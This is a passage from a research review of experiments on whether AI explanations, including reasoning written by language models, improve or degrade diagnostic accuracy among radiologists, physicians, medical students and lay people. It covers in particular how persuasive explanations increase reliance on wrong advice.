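Part of the reason may be that a true statement can support a wrong conclusion. For example, a report may accurately describe cloudy patches in the lung while the diagnosis drawn from them is wrong. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. When the advice was wrong but the explanation scored well, participants agreed with the AI about ten percentage points more often than when they saw no explanation. A hospital that checked explanations for factual errors would still face this risk.

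A small Italian study found a similar problem with risk factors. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, showed ten clinicians predictions about whether patients with COVID-19 needed to be in hospital, each with three kinds of explanation. The clinicians preferred SHAP because it was simple. They agreed with 86% of the predictions on average, although half of the predictions were wrong. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they also accepted about 72% of the wrong ones.

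This somewhat overstates the clinicians' mistakes. Bergomi and colleagues counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and some of those decisions were probably debatable. The correct predictions also came first, which may have encouraged the clinicians to trust the later ones.

The evidence conflicts on whether clinicians can tell when an explanation is helping them. In their dosing study, Nagendran and colleagues found no link between how useful doctors said the explanations were and how closely they followed the explained advice. In the study by Nicolson and colleagues, the participants who called the explanations helpful were mostly the ones whose estimates improved. Nicolson's study had only ten participants, but it measured accuracy. The dosing study measured only compliance, which can be a poor guide to whether an explanation helped,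 because a doctor who found an explanation useful for revealing a bad suggestion would have departed further from the AI's dose.

### Rare errors and small samples

Researchers deliberately include many errors because they would otherwise need many more cases to study them. The advice was wrong in 25% of cases in Prinster et al., 30% in Dratsch et al. and Kayser et al., and 50% in the Italian study. Good software makes fewer mistakes, so these experiments exaggerate the total harm from following its advice. If only 5% of the suggestions in the mammogram study had been wrong, and the inexperienced radiologists had responded to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the experiment, they would have rated about 77% of mammograms correctly, compared with about 62% at the 30% error rate.

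Clinicians might respond differently in practice than the volunteers did in these experiments. A volunteer who notices several mistakes in an hour has a reason to become suspicious, while a radiologist who has seen weeks of correct results may stop checking. Clinicians could then miss a larger share of the software's errors than the volunteers did, even if there are far fewer to miss. None of the experiments lasted long enough to test this.

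When the AI's advice is rarely wrong, persuasive explanations also tend to score better on overall accuracy. Based on the figures from Prinster and colleagues, boxes would give higher overall accuracy than example images unless more than three-quarters of the advice was wrong.

Small samples make it hard to rule out effects that would matter to patients. In the study of fetal age, the average error was 1.4 days lower with explanations. Treating the two stages as separate groups, as the researchers' test did, gives a 95% confidence interval from an improvement of nearly seven days to a worsening of nearly four. A test that paired each clinician's results would have been more sensitive.

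The shortage is worst for readings with wrong advice, which are the main test of whether explanations make care safer. Suppose an explanation raised the share of wrong advice that clinicians successfully overrule from 25% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 1,250 readings with wrong advice in each group, and more if the same people supplied several readings each. Prinster and colleagues ran one of the larger experiments and had about 220.

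## Experiments with explanations written by language models

A language model can justify almost any prediction in a few sentences of medical prose. In the X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues, readers preferred written explanations, but text alone protected them least from wrong advice. Later experiments have tested explanations written by language models on radiologists, primary care physicians, medical students and people with no medical training.

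### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The most favourable result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis.

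The researchers randomly divided the radiologists into four groups. One worked without AI. The other three got advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, each in a different form: a standard answer with little or no reasoning, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | Radiologists' accuracy where all groups got equally good advice |
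|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 77.6% |
| Standard answer | 75% | +5.0 (not significant) | 89.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 (not significant) | 95.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 94.0% |

Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw the standard answer (95% confidence interval, 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing this reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

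However, the groups did not get equally good advice. Asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer as well as its explanation, and here it gave GPT-4 one more correct diagnosis in 20. If radiologists were right 90% of the time when the advice was right, and never when it was wrong, that extra correct diagnosis would raise their score by 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.2-point lead. It probably contributed less than that, because radiologists can sometimes reach the right diagnosis despite wrong advice.

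Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. First, they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. The odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the standard answer. But the lead shrank to 2.5 points when they accounted for the time radiologists took and the length of the advice and answers. Length is part of what distinguishes step-by-step reasoning, so this adjustment may have removed some of its real effect.

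Second, they looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were correct in every group or wrong in every group. In these cases the reasoning had no significant effect, and the list of five diagnoses scored slightly higher. The published percentages imply that only eight cases qualified, and the scores are so high that the advice was probably right in all of them. The comparison is too small to rule out a benefit, and it can't show whether reasoning helps doctors reject wrong advice.

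When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists in the study followed the advice 30.4% of the time with reasoning and 30.6% with the standard answer. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 91% to 94% of the time with reasoning, compared with 81% to 90% with the standard answer. The reasoning seems to have helped by leading radiologists to accept more correct advice, with little sign that it helped them catch errors.

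Radiologists also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning contained a mistake (94.0%) than when it didn't (90.8%). If they had been checking the reasoning closely, the opposite result would have been more likely. GPT-4 alone outscored every group of radiologists, so on these cases a radiologist could have scored higher simply by agreeing with it more often.

The list of five diagnoses was the most dangerous format when the model was wrong. Radiologists followed a wrong first suggestion 80% of the time if its justification was also wrong, and 63% of the time if the justification was correct. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so the reader stops thinking of others. AMIE, the system tested in the Boston clinic, also lists its conclusions.

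The standard answer usually contained some explanation too, but it averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step version. When a woman had a mass in a blind eye, for example, it mentioned the inflammation and the growths in her liver and bones before suggesting a cancer that had started in the eye. The 7.2-point lead therefore mostly measures the advantage of long explanations over short ones.

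### The same advice with and without reasons

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, avoided the problem of unequal advice by generating GPT-4o's answers to 817 exam questions in advance. GPT-4o answered 73.4% of them correctly. The researchers then gave each of 257 medical students in Wuhan 15 of the questions, along with GPT-4o's recommendations. About half of the students also saw a paragraph of reasoning.

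Each question described a patient and offered five medicines. Students divided 100 percentage points among the five before and after seeing the advice, and they earned more money for putting points on the correct one. The explanations raised the share given to the correct medicine by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. Because the advice was usually right, the share rose by 3.3 points on average.

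The point allocations also let the researchers work out how much students trusted the advice. Let p be the probability a student first gives to the recommended medicine, and m the accuracy of the AI. If the AI's mistakes fall equally on the other four options, the student should change p to:

p × m / [p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − m) / 4]

A student who starts at 30% should therefore move to about 82% when an AI that is 73% accurate recommends that medicine. Students who saw explanations behaved as if the AI were 88% accurate when its advice was right, which would take this student to 93%. When its advice was wrong, they behaved as if it were 79% accurate, which would take the student to 87%. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but gave bad advice more weight than the AI's accuracy justified.

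The explanations caused only part of this excess trust. On average, they made students act as if the AI were 4.3 points more accurate, so students who saw no explanation also overrated it.

Telling students how uncertain the AI was did not protect them from misleading explanations. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw two options with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the advice was wrong, the explanation lowered scores by 3.1 points among students who saw a single recommendation and by 6.6 points among those who saw probabilities. Khanna and colleagues think the probabilities make students unsure, and a convincing explanation then persuades them to choose the wrong answer.

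In an exploratory analysis, students who were knowledgeable and suitably unsure of themselves gained only 3.6 points from explanations when the AI was right, and lost 12.4 points when it was wrong. With the AI at 73.4% accuracy, they lost about 0.7 points on average. Weaker students who were too sure of themselves gained an average of 9.9 points. Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI is very confident, or only to less competent users. They calculated that either policy would work better than always showing explanations to everyone, but they did not test either on a new group of students.

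### Lay people judging moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without AI. The researchers arranged the images so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two.

Some participants saw only an image classifier's prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same label, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from people's unaided judgements.

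| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most damage when it was wrong, as one would expect if people were just agreeing with the AI more often. Xu and colleagues found that the extra damage from written explanations, compared with the plain prediction, was statistically significant, but the differences in overall accuracy between the four versions were not.

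These figures come from the preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's article *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

The written explanations applied real warning signs to ambiguous features more often than they described features that weren't there, which was rare. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and the explanation from GPT-4V was that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a recognised sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles are asymmetric too, which most lay people, unlike dermatologists, would not know.

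GPT-4V also generated its explanations for another model's predictions, so the text gave plausible reasons for a prediction, not a record of how the classifier reached it. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for quality. When the AI was right, low-quality text still improved people's accuracy by about 12 points more than low-quality heat maps did. When the AI was wrong, people who read the text were also worse at recognising which of their own answers to doubt.

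### How accurate the AI has to be

Whether a persuasive explanation raises average accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If a is the AI's accuracy, the expected gains for lay people, in points, are:

written explanation: 13.4a − 21.1(1 − a)

prediction alone: 8.6a − 14.6(1 − a)

At an accuracy of 83.3%, these come to about 7.7 and 4.7 points. The written explanation adds 4.8 points when the AI is right and subtracts 6.5 when the AI is wrong, so the two versions give equal results on average when the AI's accuracy, a, is about 58% (4.8a = 6.5(1 − a)). Above that level, people do better on average with the written explanation.

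At the break-even point, lay people would do worse with the AI than without it. The prediction alone lowers their accuracy if the AI is right less than 63% of the time, and the written explanation lowers it if the AI is right less than 61% of the time. By this measure, written explanations raise average accuracy for any AI accurate enough to be worth using. The same calculation for the students in Wuhan gives a break-even point of about 44%.

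These thresholds are rough. Each person saw only two wrong predictions, so the estimates for wrong advice are less certain than those for right advice. The calculation also assumes that people would respond the same way to a better or worse AI.

Average accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, however harmful they are. If the AI were right on 83.3% of 1,000 images, the written explanations would lead to about 40 more correct answers than the plain prediction on the images the AI got right, and about 11 fewer on those it got wrong. The explanations would therefore do more harm than good if each of the 11 extra mistakes mattered more than about 3.7 times as much as each of the 40 extra correct answers.

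That could easily be true for skin cancer, because missing a melanoma can delay treatment of a deadly cancer, while mistaking a harmless mole for one usually leads to an unnecessary appointment. Across all versions, AI improved accuracy on harmless moles by 11.1 points. Half of the images showed melanomas and the overall gain was 6.1 points, so accuracy on melanomas can have risen by only about one point. The published averages don't show which kind of mistake the written explanations added.

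### Primary care physicians and medical students

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task: identifying skin conditions from a photograph, with no patient history. The physicians could enter up to three diagnoses. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's expected accuracy was about 79%.

The physicians gained 25.8 points with the plain prediction and 17.7 points with a written explanation. The 8.1-point difference was not significant (95% confidence interval from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4). The explanations may have reduced the physicians' gain, but the study can't establish that they did.

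Wrong AI predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient. In Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that "a bad explanation gets caught" because a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against their training.

The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this because physicians were right only 11.5% of the time to begin with. Even if they had copied every wrong prediction, their accuracy on those images would have dropped to zero, a loss of only about 11 points. Lay people, who started at about 70%, lost 21 points. A better test would count how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis.

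Other results suggest that the physicians were cautious. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, and the correct diagnosis was among the three they listed about 60% of the time. Many seem to have added the AI's suggestion to their list without putting it first. This would protect patients when the AI was wrong, but here it also led physicians to rank many correct suggestions too low.

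The written explanations may have helped physicians judge how reliable their own answers were. Their confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had the explanations (0.49) than when they worked without AI (0.08). This could make care safer even if accuracy stayed the same, because a doctor who recognises that a diagnosis is doubtful can order a biopsy or consult a dermatologist.

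The researchers also tested 320 medical students to compare people with different training on the same task. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. A larger share of them were also "deferential", which the researchers defined as giving correct answers only on images where the AI was correct.

This definition does not separate deference from lack of skill. A student who recognises none of the conditions will misdiagnose the two or three images that the AI got wrong, and will count as deferential without having copied its mistakes. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people had done worse before they saw any advice (among lay people, they scored 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others). Weak participants would be more likely to fit the definition even if they deferred no more than anyone else, though they may well defer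 more.

### Seeing the advice first

Xu and colleagues also varied when people saw the AI's advice. In the human-first version, people made a judgement and then revised it with the AI's advice visible. In the AI-first version, they saw the advice from the start and then reconsidered after the researchers hid it.

The order made almost no difference to final accuracy. The two versions differed by half a point among lay people and by two points among physicians, and neither difference was significant. The comparison is imperfect because people in one version could see the advice when they gave their final answer, while people in the other had to remember it.

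Seeing the AI's answer first increased the share of people who counted as deferential. The increase averaged 8.4 percentage points among lay people, which was not significant after adjustment. It was largest, at 19 points, among physicians given written explanations. Xu and colleagues also report that when the AI was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they saw its answer first. They recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

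That recommendation is sensible, but this experiment gives it only modest support because of the problem with the measure of deference and the similar final scores. The physicians also appeared to resist wrong advice, but that result came from the human-first version. They may be less cautious with a product that opens with a diagnosis and a persuasive paragraph.

### Explanations written to mislead

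In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration in novice medical students*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students who had not yet started their main clinical rotations to receive no explanations, correct explanations, or only plausible but misleading ones. Misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it.

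*Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* (Solan, 2026) reports that each group had 37 students, who answered 25 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The misleading explanations often used true premises to support a false conclusion.

| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
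| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Wrong answers that matched the option the misleading text promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence, on a 3-point scale | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Correct and misleading explanations raised confidence by almost the same amount. Students who read correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but those who read misleading explanations were about equally confident in both, so feeling unsure was no longer a sign that they had made a mistake.

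It is harder to interpret why correct explanations didn't help. Based on the figures in the table, students in the misleading group chose the promoted wrong option on about 64% of all questions. If the correct explanations supported the right option just as clearly, far more than 23% of students should have chosen it. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026), an editorial on the trial, cites evidence that people learn less deeply from fluent, ready-made answers. But a student doesn't need deep knowledge to pick an option that the text supports. The correct explanations may have pointed to an answer less directly than the misleading ones.

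The students also knew very little about the questions. Without help they scored 21%, about what they would get by guessing among five options. Because nobody saw an AI's answer without an explanation, the trial can't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of being steered towards an option. But it does show that novices can't be relied on to notice when fluent medical reasoning is false.

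More training may not be enough to prevent this. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, whose suggestions contained deliberate errors for one group only. About 70% of participants consulted it, and the group exposed to errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. This trial also tested advice and explanation together, but its participants were qualified doctors who had learned about the risks of AI.

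### What stronger models might change

All the language models in these experiments are now old. Spitzer and colleagues ran their study in late 2025 with a version of GPT-4 from February 2024, and Xu and colleagues used GPT-4V. Newer models are much better at many medical tasks, which could change some results more than others.

The advantage of step-by-step reasoning in the radiology study is one of the results most likely to change, because many newer models reason before they answer, even if the user asks only for a diagnosis. The standard answer and the explained answer should then be about equally accurate, and any remaining advantage would come from the explanation itself. Spitzer and colleagues also expect lists of possible diagnoses to become more useful as models improve, since doctors who accept the first suggestion will be wrong less often.

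Persuasion would also help more on average if the AI were more accurate. If lay people responded as they did in the mole experiment, an AI that was right 95% of the time would raise their accuracy by 11.7 points with written explanations and 7.4 without. The prediction alone would then be safer only if each extra mistake caused by the explanations did more than about 14 times as much harm as each extra correct answer did good.

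There is less reason to expect people to get better at spotting the errors that remain. Those errors will probably come in harder cases, where the reader is also less likely to know the answer, and a model that writes better may defend them more convincingly. Khanna and colleagues predict that better explanations will make the problem worse for this reason. None of these experiments tested that prediction, and a newer model might instead express more doubt when it is likely to be wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious explanations might have misled fewer people.

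Progress has also been uneven. In October 2026, the dermatologist Magnus Lynch tested two leading language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 200 biopsied skin lesions with six possible diagnoses. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) reports that each model chose the right diagnosis for about 42% of the lesions, while an image classifier with a 2015 design was right for 62%. Both language models mistook a melanoma on an ear for a harmless growth and said the patient could be discharged.

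These lesions were harder than most, because each had worried a clinician enough to order a biopsy. But the test suggests that the lay people in the mole experiment got better advice than many people get from a chatbot, because the predictions they saw came from a specialised classifier and the language model only wrote the explanation. When someone sends a photograph of a mole to a general chatbot, the language model produces both the diagnosis and the persuasive text.

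## Reviews of the experiments, and when explanations help

Most experiments on explanations were too small to detect a modest benefit. A meta-analysis can detect smaller effects by pooling many experiments and giving more weight to the precise ones. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments from 27 articles across all fields in which people used AI to help them choose from a fixed set of answers.

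### The average gain from explanations

Haag compared explained AI with no AI (4,589 participants) and with AI that gave advice but no explanation (7,706 participants). Haag reports the results as standardised mean differences, which are the gap between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 would mean a gain of 5 percentage points.

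| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI against unexplained AI | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, feature attributions and heat maps only | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, similar examples only | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| The same, changed versions of the case only | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

With that standard deviation, people given the AI's advice with an explanation would score about five points higher than people working alone, but less than one point higher than people given the advice without an explanation. Most of the benefit seems to come from the advice. The types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, but the intervals in the last two rows are wide, so a real difference is possible.

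Even the small estimated gain over unexplained AI may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether the researchers assigned people to groups at random and whether they might have reported results selectively. The gain was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled gain fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, and was no longer statistically significant. The comparison with no AI did not show this pattern.

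Haag pooled average accuracy, which does not show how people responded to wrong advice. Haag also left out experiments in which the same people tried several versions of a system. That design is common in clinical research, so the pooled figure may not hold for clinicians.

### Why counts of favourable studies mislead

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The studies were too varied to pool, so the reviewers counted how many reported a benefit. For each outcome, the table covers the studies that measured it directly.

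| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic performance and decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

On this count, explanations improved diagnosis in 68% of the studies that measured it. But a count gives a study of six clinicians the same weight as a study of a hundred, and the median study had ten. In a study that small, a difference usually has to be large to be statistically significant, so a significant result is likely to exaggerate the true effect. If researchers are also less likely to publish small studies that find nothing, the count will favour explanations even more. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, partly because of their size.

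Many of the comparisons also can't isolate the effect of the explanation. The reviewers accepted studies that compared explained AI with either unexplained AI or no AI. They counted the experiment with 35 neurosurgeons as a success, although nearly all the gain came before the surgeons saw the heat map. When the heat map led surgeons to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

A stricter review was less favourable to explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) included only studies with at least 30 health professionals. Of the 13 that tested how explanations affected performance, five (38%) found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. However, the two reviews covered different studies, and the second was not limited to images.

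Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, with or without explanations, and classed the findings of 121 as positive. They warn that this count is not an estimate of how well such collaboration works, because "positive" could mean a more accurate diagnosis, a faster one or a user who liked the software.

Some areas have almost no evidence on whether explanations help. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reviewed 20 studies of scans done at the bedside or in small clinics. None of them tested whether clinicians understood an explanation or changed a decision because of it.

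### Studies of trust

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) found ten studies published by March 2023 for their review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*. Five studies found that explanations increased clinicians' trust in AI, and three found no clear effect. In the other two, trust could rise or fall depending on the explanation. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias, and some did not test a working system. The largest asked 295 doctors in Taiwan whether they would be more willing to use AI that explained itself, so it measured what they expected to do.

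None of the ten studies tried to establish how much trust would be appropriate. The one that came closest to addressing safety asked 41 doctors and pharmacists to judge chemotherapy prescriptions. Explanations made them more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but did not help them identify the incorrect ones. In interviews for a related study, clinicians said they skipped explanations that were long or seemed redundant, and looked for ones that confirmed what they already thought.

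Later research has mostly continued to ask clinicians how they feel. Of the 140 studies Strong and colleagues reviewed, 57 measured trust, but only six checked whether clinicians' trust matched the system's accuracy. Clinicians' reports of their own understanding can also be wrong. A study of 27 ophthalmologists, included in the imaging review, found that they often overestimated how well they had understood the explanations.

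### The user's skill and the AI's accuracy

Suppose an explanation makes a clinician give way to the AI more often when the two disagree, whether or not the AI is right. Let a be the AI's accuracy, h the clinician's accuracy when working alone, and s the extra share of disagreements in which the clinician now switches to the AI's answer. Switching gains a correct answer if only the AI was right and loses one if only the clinician was right. Cases in which both were right or both were wrong make no difference. On average, then:

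change in accuracy = s × (a − h)

If the AI is right 80% of the time and its explanation leads doctors to adopt its answer in an extra 20% of cases, the accuracy of a junior doctor who is right 60% of the time rises by four percentage points, while that of a specialist who is right 90% of the time falls by two. The same persuasive explanation could therefore improve accuracy in one experiment and reduce it in another.

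To help the specialist, the explanation would have to be more convincing when the AI is right than when it is wrong. If the two make their mistakes independently, the AI is right and the specialist wrong in 8% of cases, and the specialist is right and the AI wrong in 18%. The explanation would therefore have to be more than 2.25 times as likely to change the specialist's mind in the first group as in the second.

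Evidence on expertise partly fits this account. Jackson and colleagues found six studies in which AI helped non-experts more than experts, two in which it helped experts more, and nine in which it helped both about equally. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. These comparisons mostly concern AI in general. The clearest result on explanations comes from the study of students in Wuhan, in which written reasons helped weak, overconfident students and slightly harmed knowledgeable ones.

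The AI's accuracy affects clinicians' performance more consistently than explanations do. In nine of the ten studies that Jackson and colleagues could compare, clinicians performed worse when the advice was wrong. Three studies found that explanations increased this harm. Two others found that clinicians trusted the AI less after reading its explanation for a wrong answer, so explanations can sometimes expose a mistake. Haag could not test whether the AI's accuracy accounted for the varied results, because too few of the pooled studies reported the necessary data.

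### Whether checking is easier than solving

Explanations may expose mistakes only when they make an answer easy to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a large maze. Finding the way out is slow, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can see whether the line crosses a wall. A person can then accept the good routes and spend time only on the mazes the AI got wrong. The person and the AI together can do better than either would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

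Most explanations in medicine do not let clinicians check the model's answer. For example, a nurse cannot tell whether a patient has sepsis from a list of the main inputs to a sepsis score. Fok and Weld argue that even a perfectly faithful list cannot be used to verify the answer, so its faithfulness to the model hardly matters for this purpose.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results, nearly all from outside medicine, by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people and AI together outperformed both people alone and AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's prediction and confidence score, without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations were checkable when the results were already known. In the one clinical study on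 their list, on treating sepsis, people and AI together did not outperform both people alone and AI alone.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right, and accept the answer when checking takes too much effort. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time.

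In the first experiment, some people saw only the AI's chosen exit and others also saw its route. On small and medium mazes, seeing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Mazes of this size were hard to solve, but checking the route was still fairly easy.

The researchers then changed how easy the explanation was to check. Listing the route as directions ("left, up, right") protected people from wrong answers no better than giving the answer alone. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

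The maze explanations were unusually helpful because every wrong answer came with a visibly impossible route. A wrong diagnosis can come with a true and relevant finding, as in the X-ray reports that misled readers in the study by Kayser and colleagues, so the maze results can't show that a better-designed heat map would catch diagnostic errors. They do suggest first testing explanations that a doctor can check quickly, such as a box around a suspected fracture or a quotation from the notes saying that the patient takes warfarin. A bad explanation still doesn't prove that the answer is wrong.

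### Arguments on both sides, similar cases and displayed uncertainty

Some designers try to make clinicians think harder instead of making the answer easier to check. One method, called cognitive forcing, makes users pause or do some work before they see the AI's reasoning. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which cognitive forcing led people to accept fewer wrong predictions, but also fewer correct ones. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

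Only two studies in the imaging review found that explanations made care safer, and both used designs of this kind. In one, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. Their diagnoses were more accurate than with a single prediction, and their trust better matched the AI's reliability. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a coloured overlay, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The reviewers think such formats work because clinicians have to compare alternatives. That is plausible, but the two studies included only 26 clinicians, too few to establish it, and Haag found no overall advantage for similar examples.

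Another approach is to display the AI's confidence in each answer. This is useful only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers marked "70%" are right. Clinicians could then take more care over the doubtful cases. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies of displayed confidence with at least 30 clinicians. In one, displaying it improved diagnosis on average, but clinicians did worse when it was high, perhaps because they stopped checking. The other was the X-ray experiment by Prinster and colleagues, in which radiologists benefited from boxes only when the displayed confidence was low.

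Showing the AI's uncertainty can also make misleading explanations more harmful, as it did for the students in Wuhan, so a vendor that offers both features should test them together.

### A GPT-4 system that compared its reasoning with the clinician's

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, built a system that examines the clinician's reasoning as well as giving its own. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse a case and then compare its conclusions with the clinician's. A table showed which diagnoses each had suggested, with the evidence for and against every diagnosis. The clinician could question the system before giving a final answer.

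Seventy American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the AI's analysis either before or after making their own. Other doctors, who did not know who had written the answers, scored the answers on their diagnoses, evidence and proposed next steps.

| Who gave the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
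| Doctors with ordinary reference sources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the AI's analysis. Some of their rise to 82% may have come from seeing the case a second time. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI's analysis led to a higher score in 36% of cases and a lower one in 8%.

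The trial can't show whether the comparison table helped, because no group used GPT-4 without it. Everett and colleagues point to an earlier trial with the same cases, in which ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' scores, and attribute the difference to their design. But the doctors in the earlier trial had less experience with such tools. About a third had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new trial. The doctors in the new trial also did no better than GPT-4 alone, so there is no sign that comparing the two sets of reasoning improved on the AI's answers.

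### Whether the clinician or the AI should go first

Strong and colleagues recommend that clinicians reason independently before they see an AI's recommendation, to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Xu and colleagues recommended the same after their skin experiments.

Average scores give this advice little support. In the GPT-4 trial, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 3.0 points higher overall, which was not significant (95% confidence interval, −1.7 to 7.6). They scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was significant (1.1 to 16). Jackson and colleagues found only one study that compared the two orders, and it also favoured showing the AI's output first. Xu and colleagues found almost no difference in final accuracy between the orders.

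We would expect this if seeing the AI first makes doctors follow it more. GPT-4 alone scored 12 points higher than the doctors did without it, so in this trial following it more would usually help. Following a system more would do harm if it were less accurate than its users. An independent first judgement should help most when GPT-4 is wrong, but Everett and colleagues did not report separately how doctors responded to its mistakes. Xu and colleagues did look at wrong advice, and found that people who saw it first did worse.

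Committing to an answer does not fully protect doctors from the AI's mistakes. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that doctors who had already made a correct diagnosis sometimes abandoned it for the AI's wrong one.

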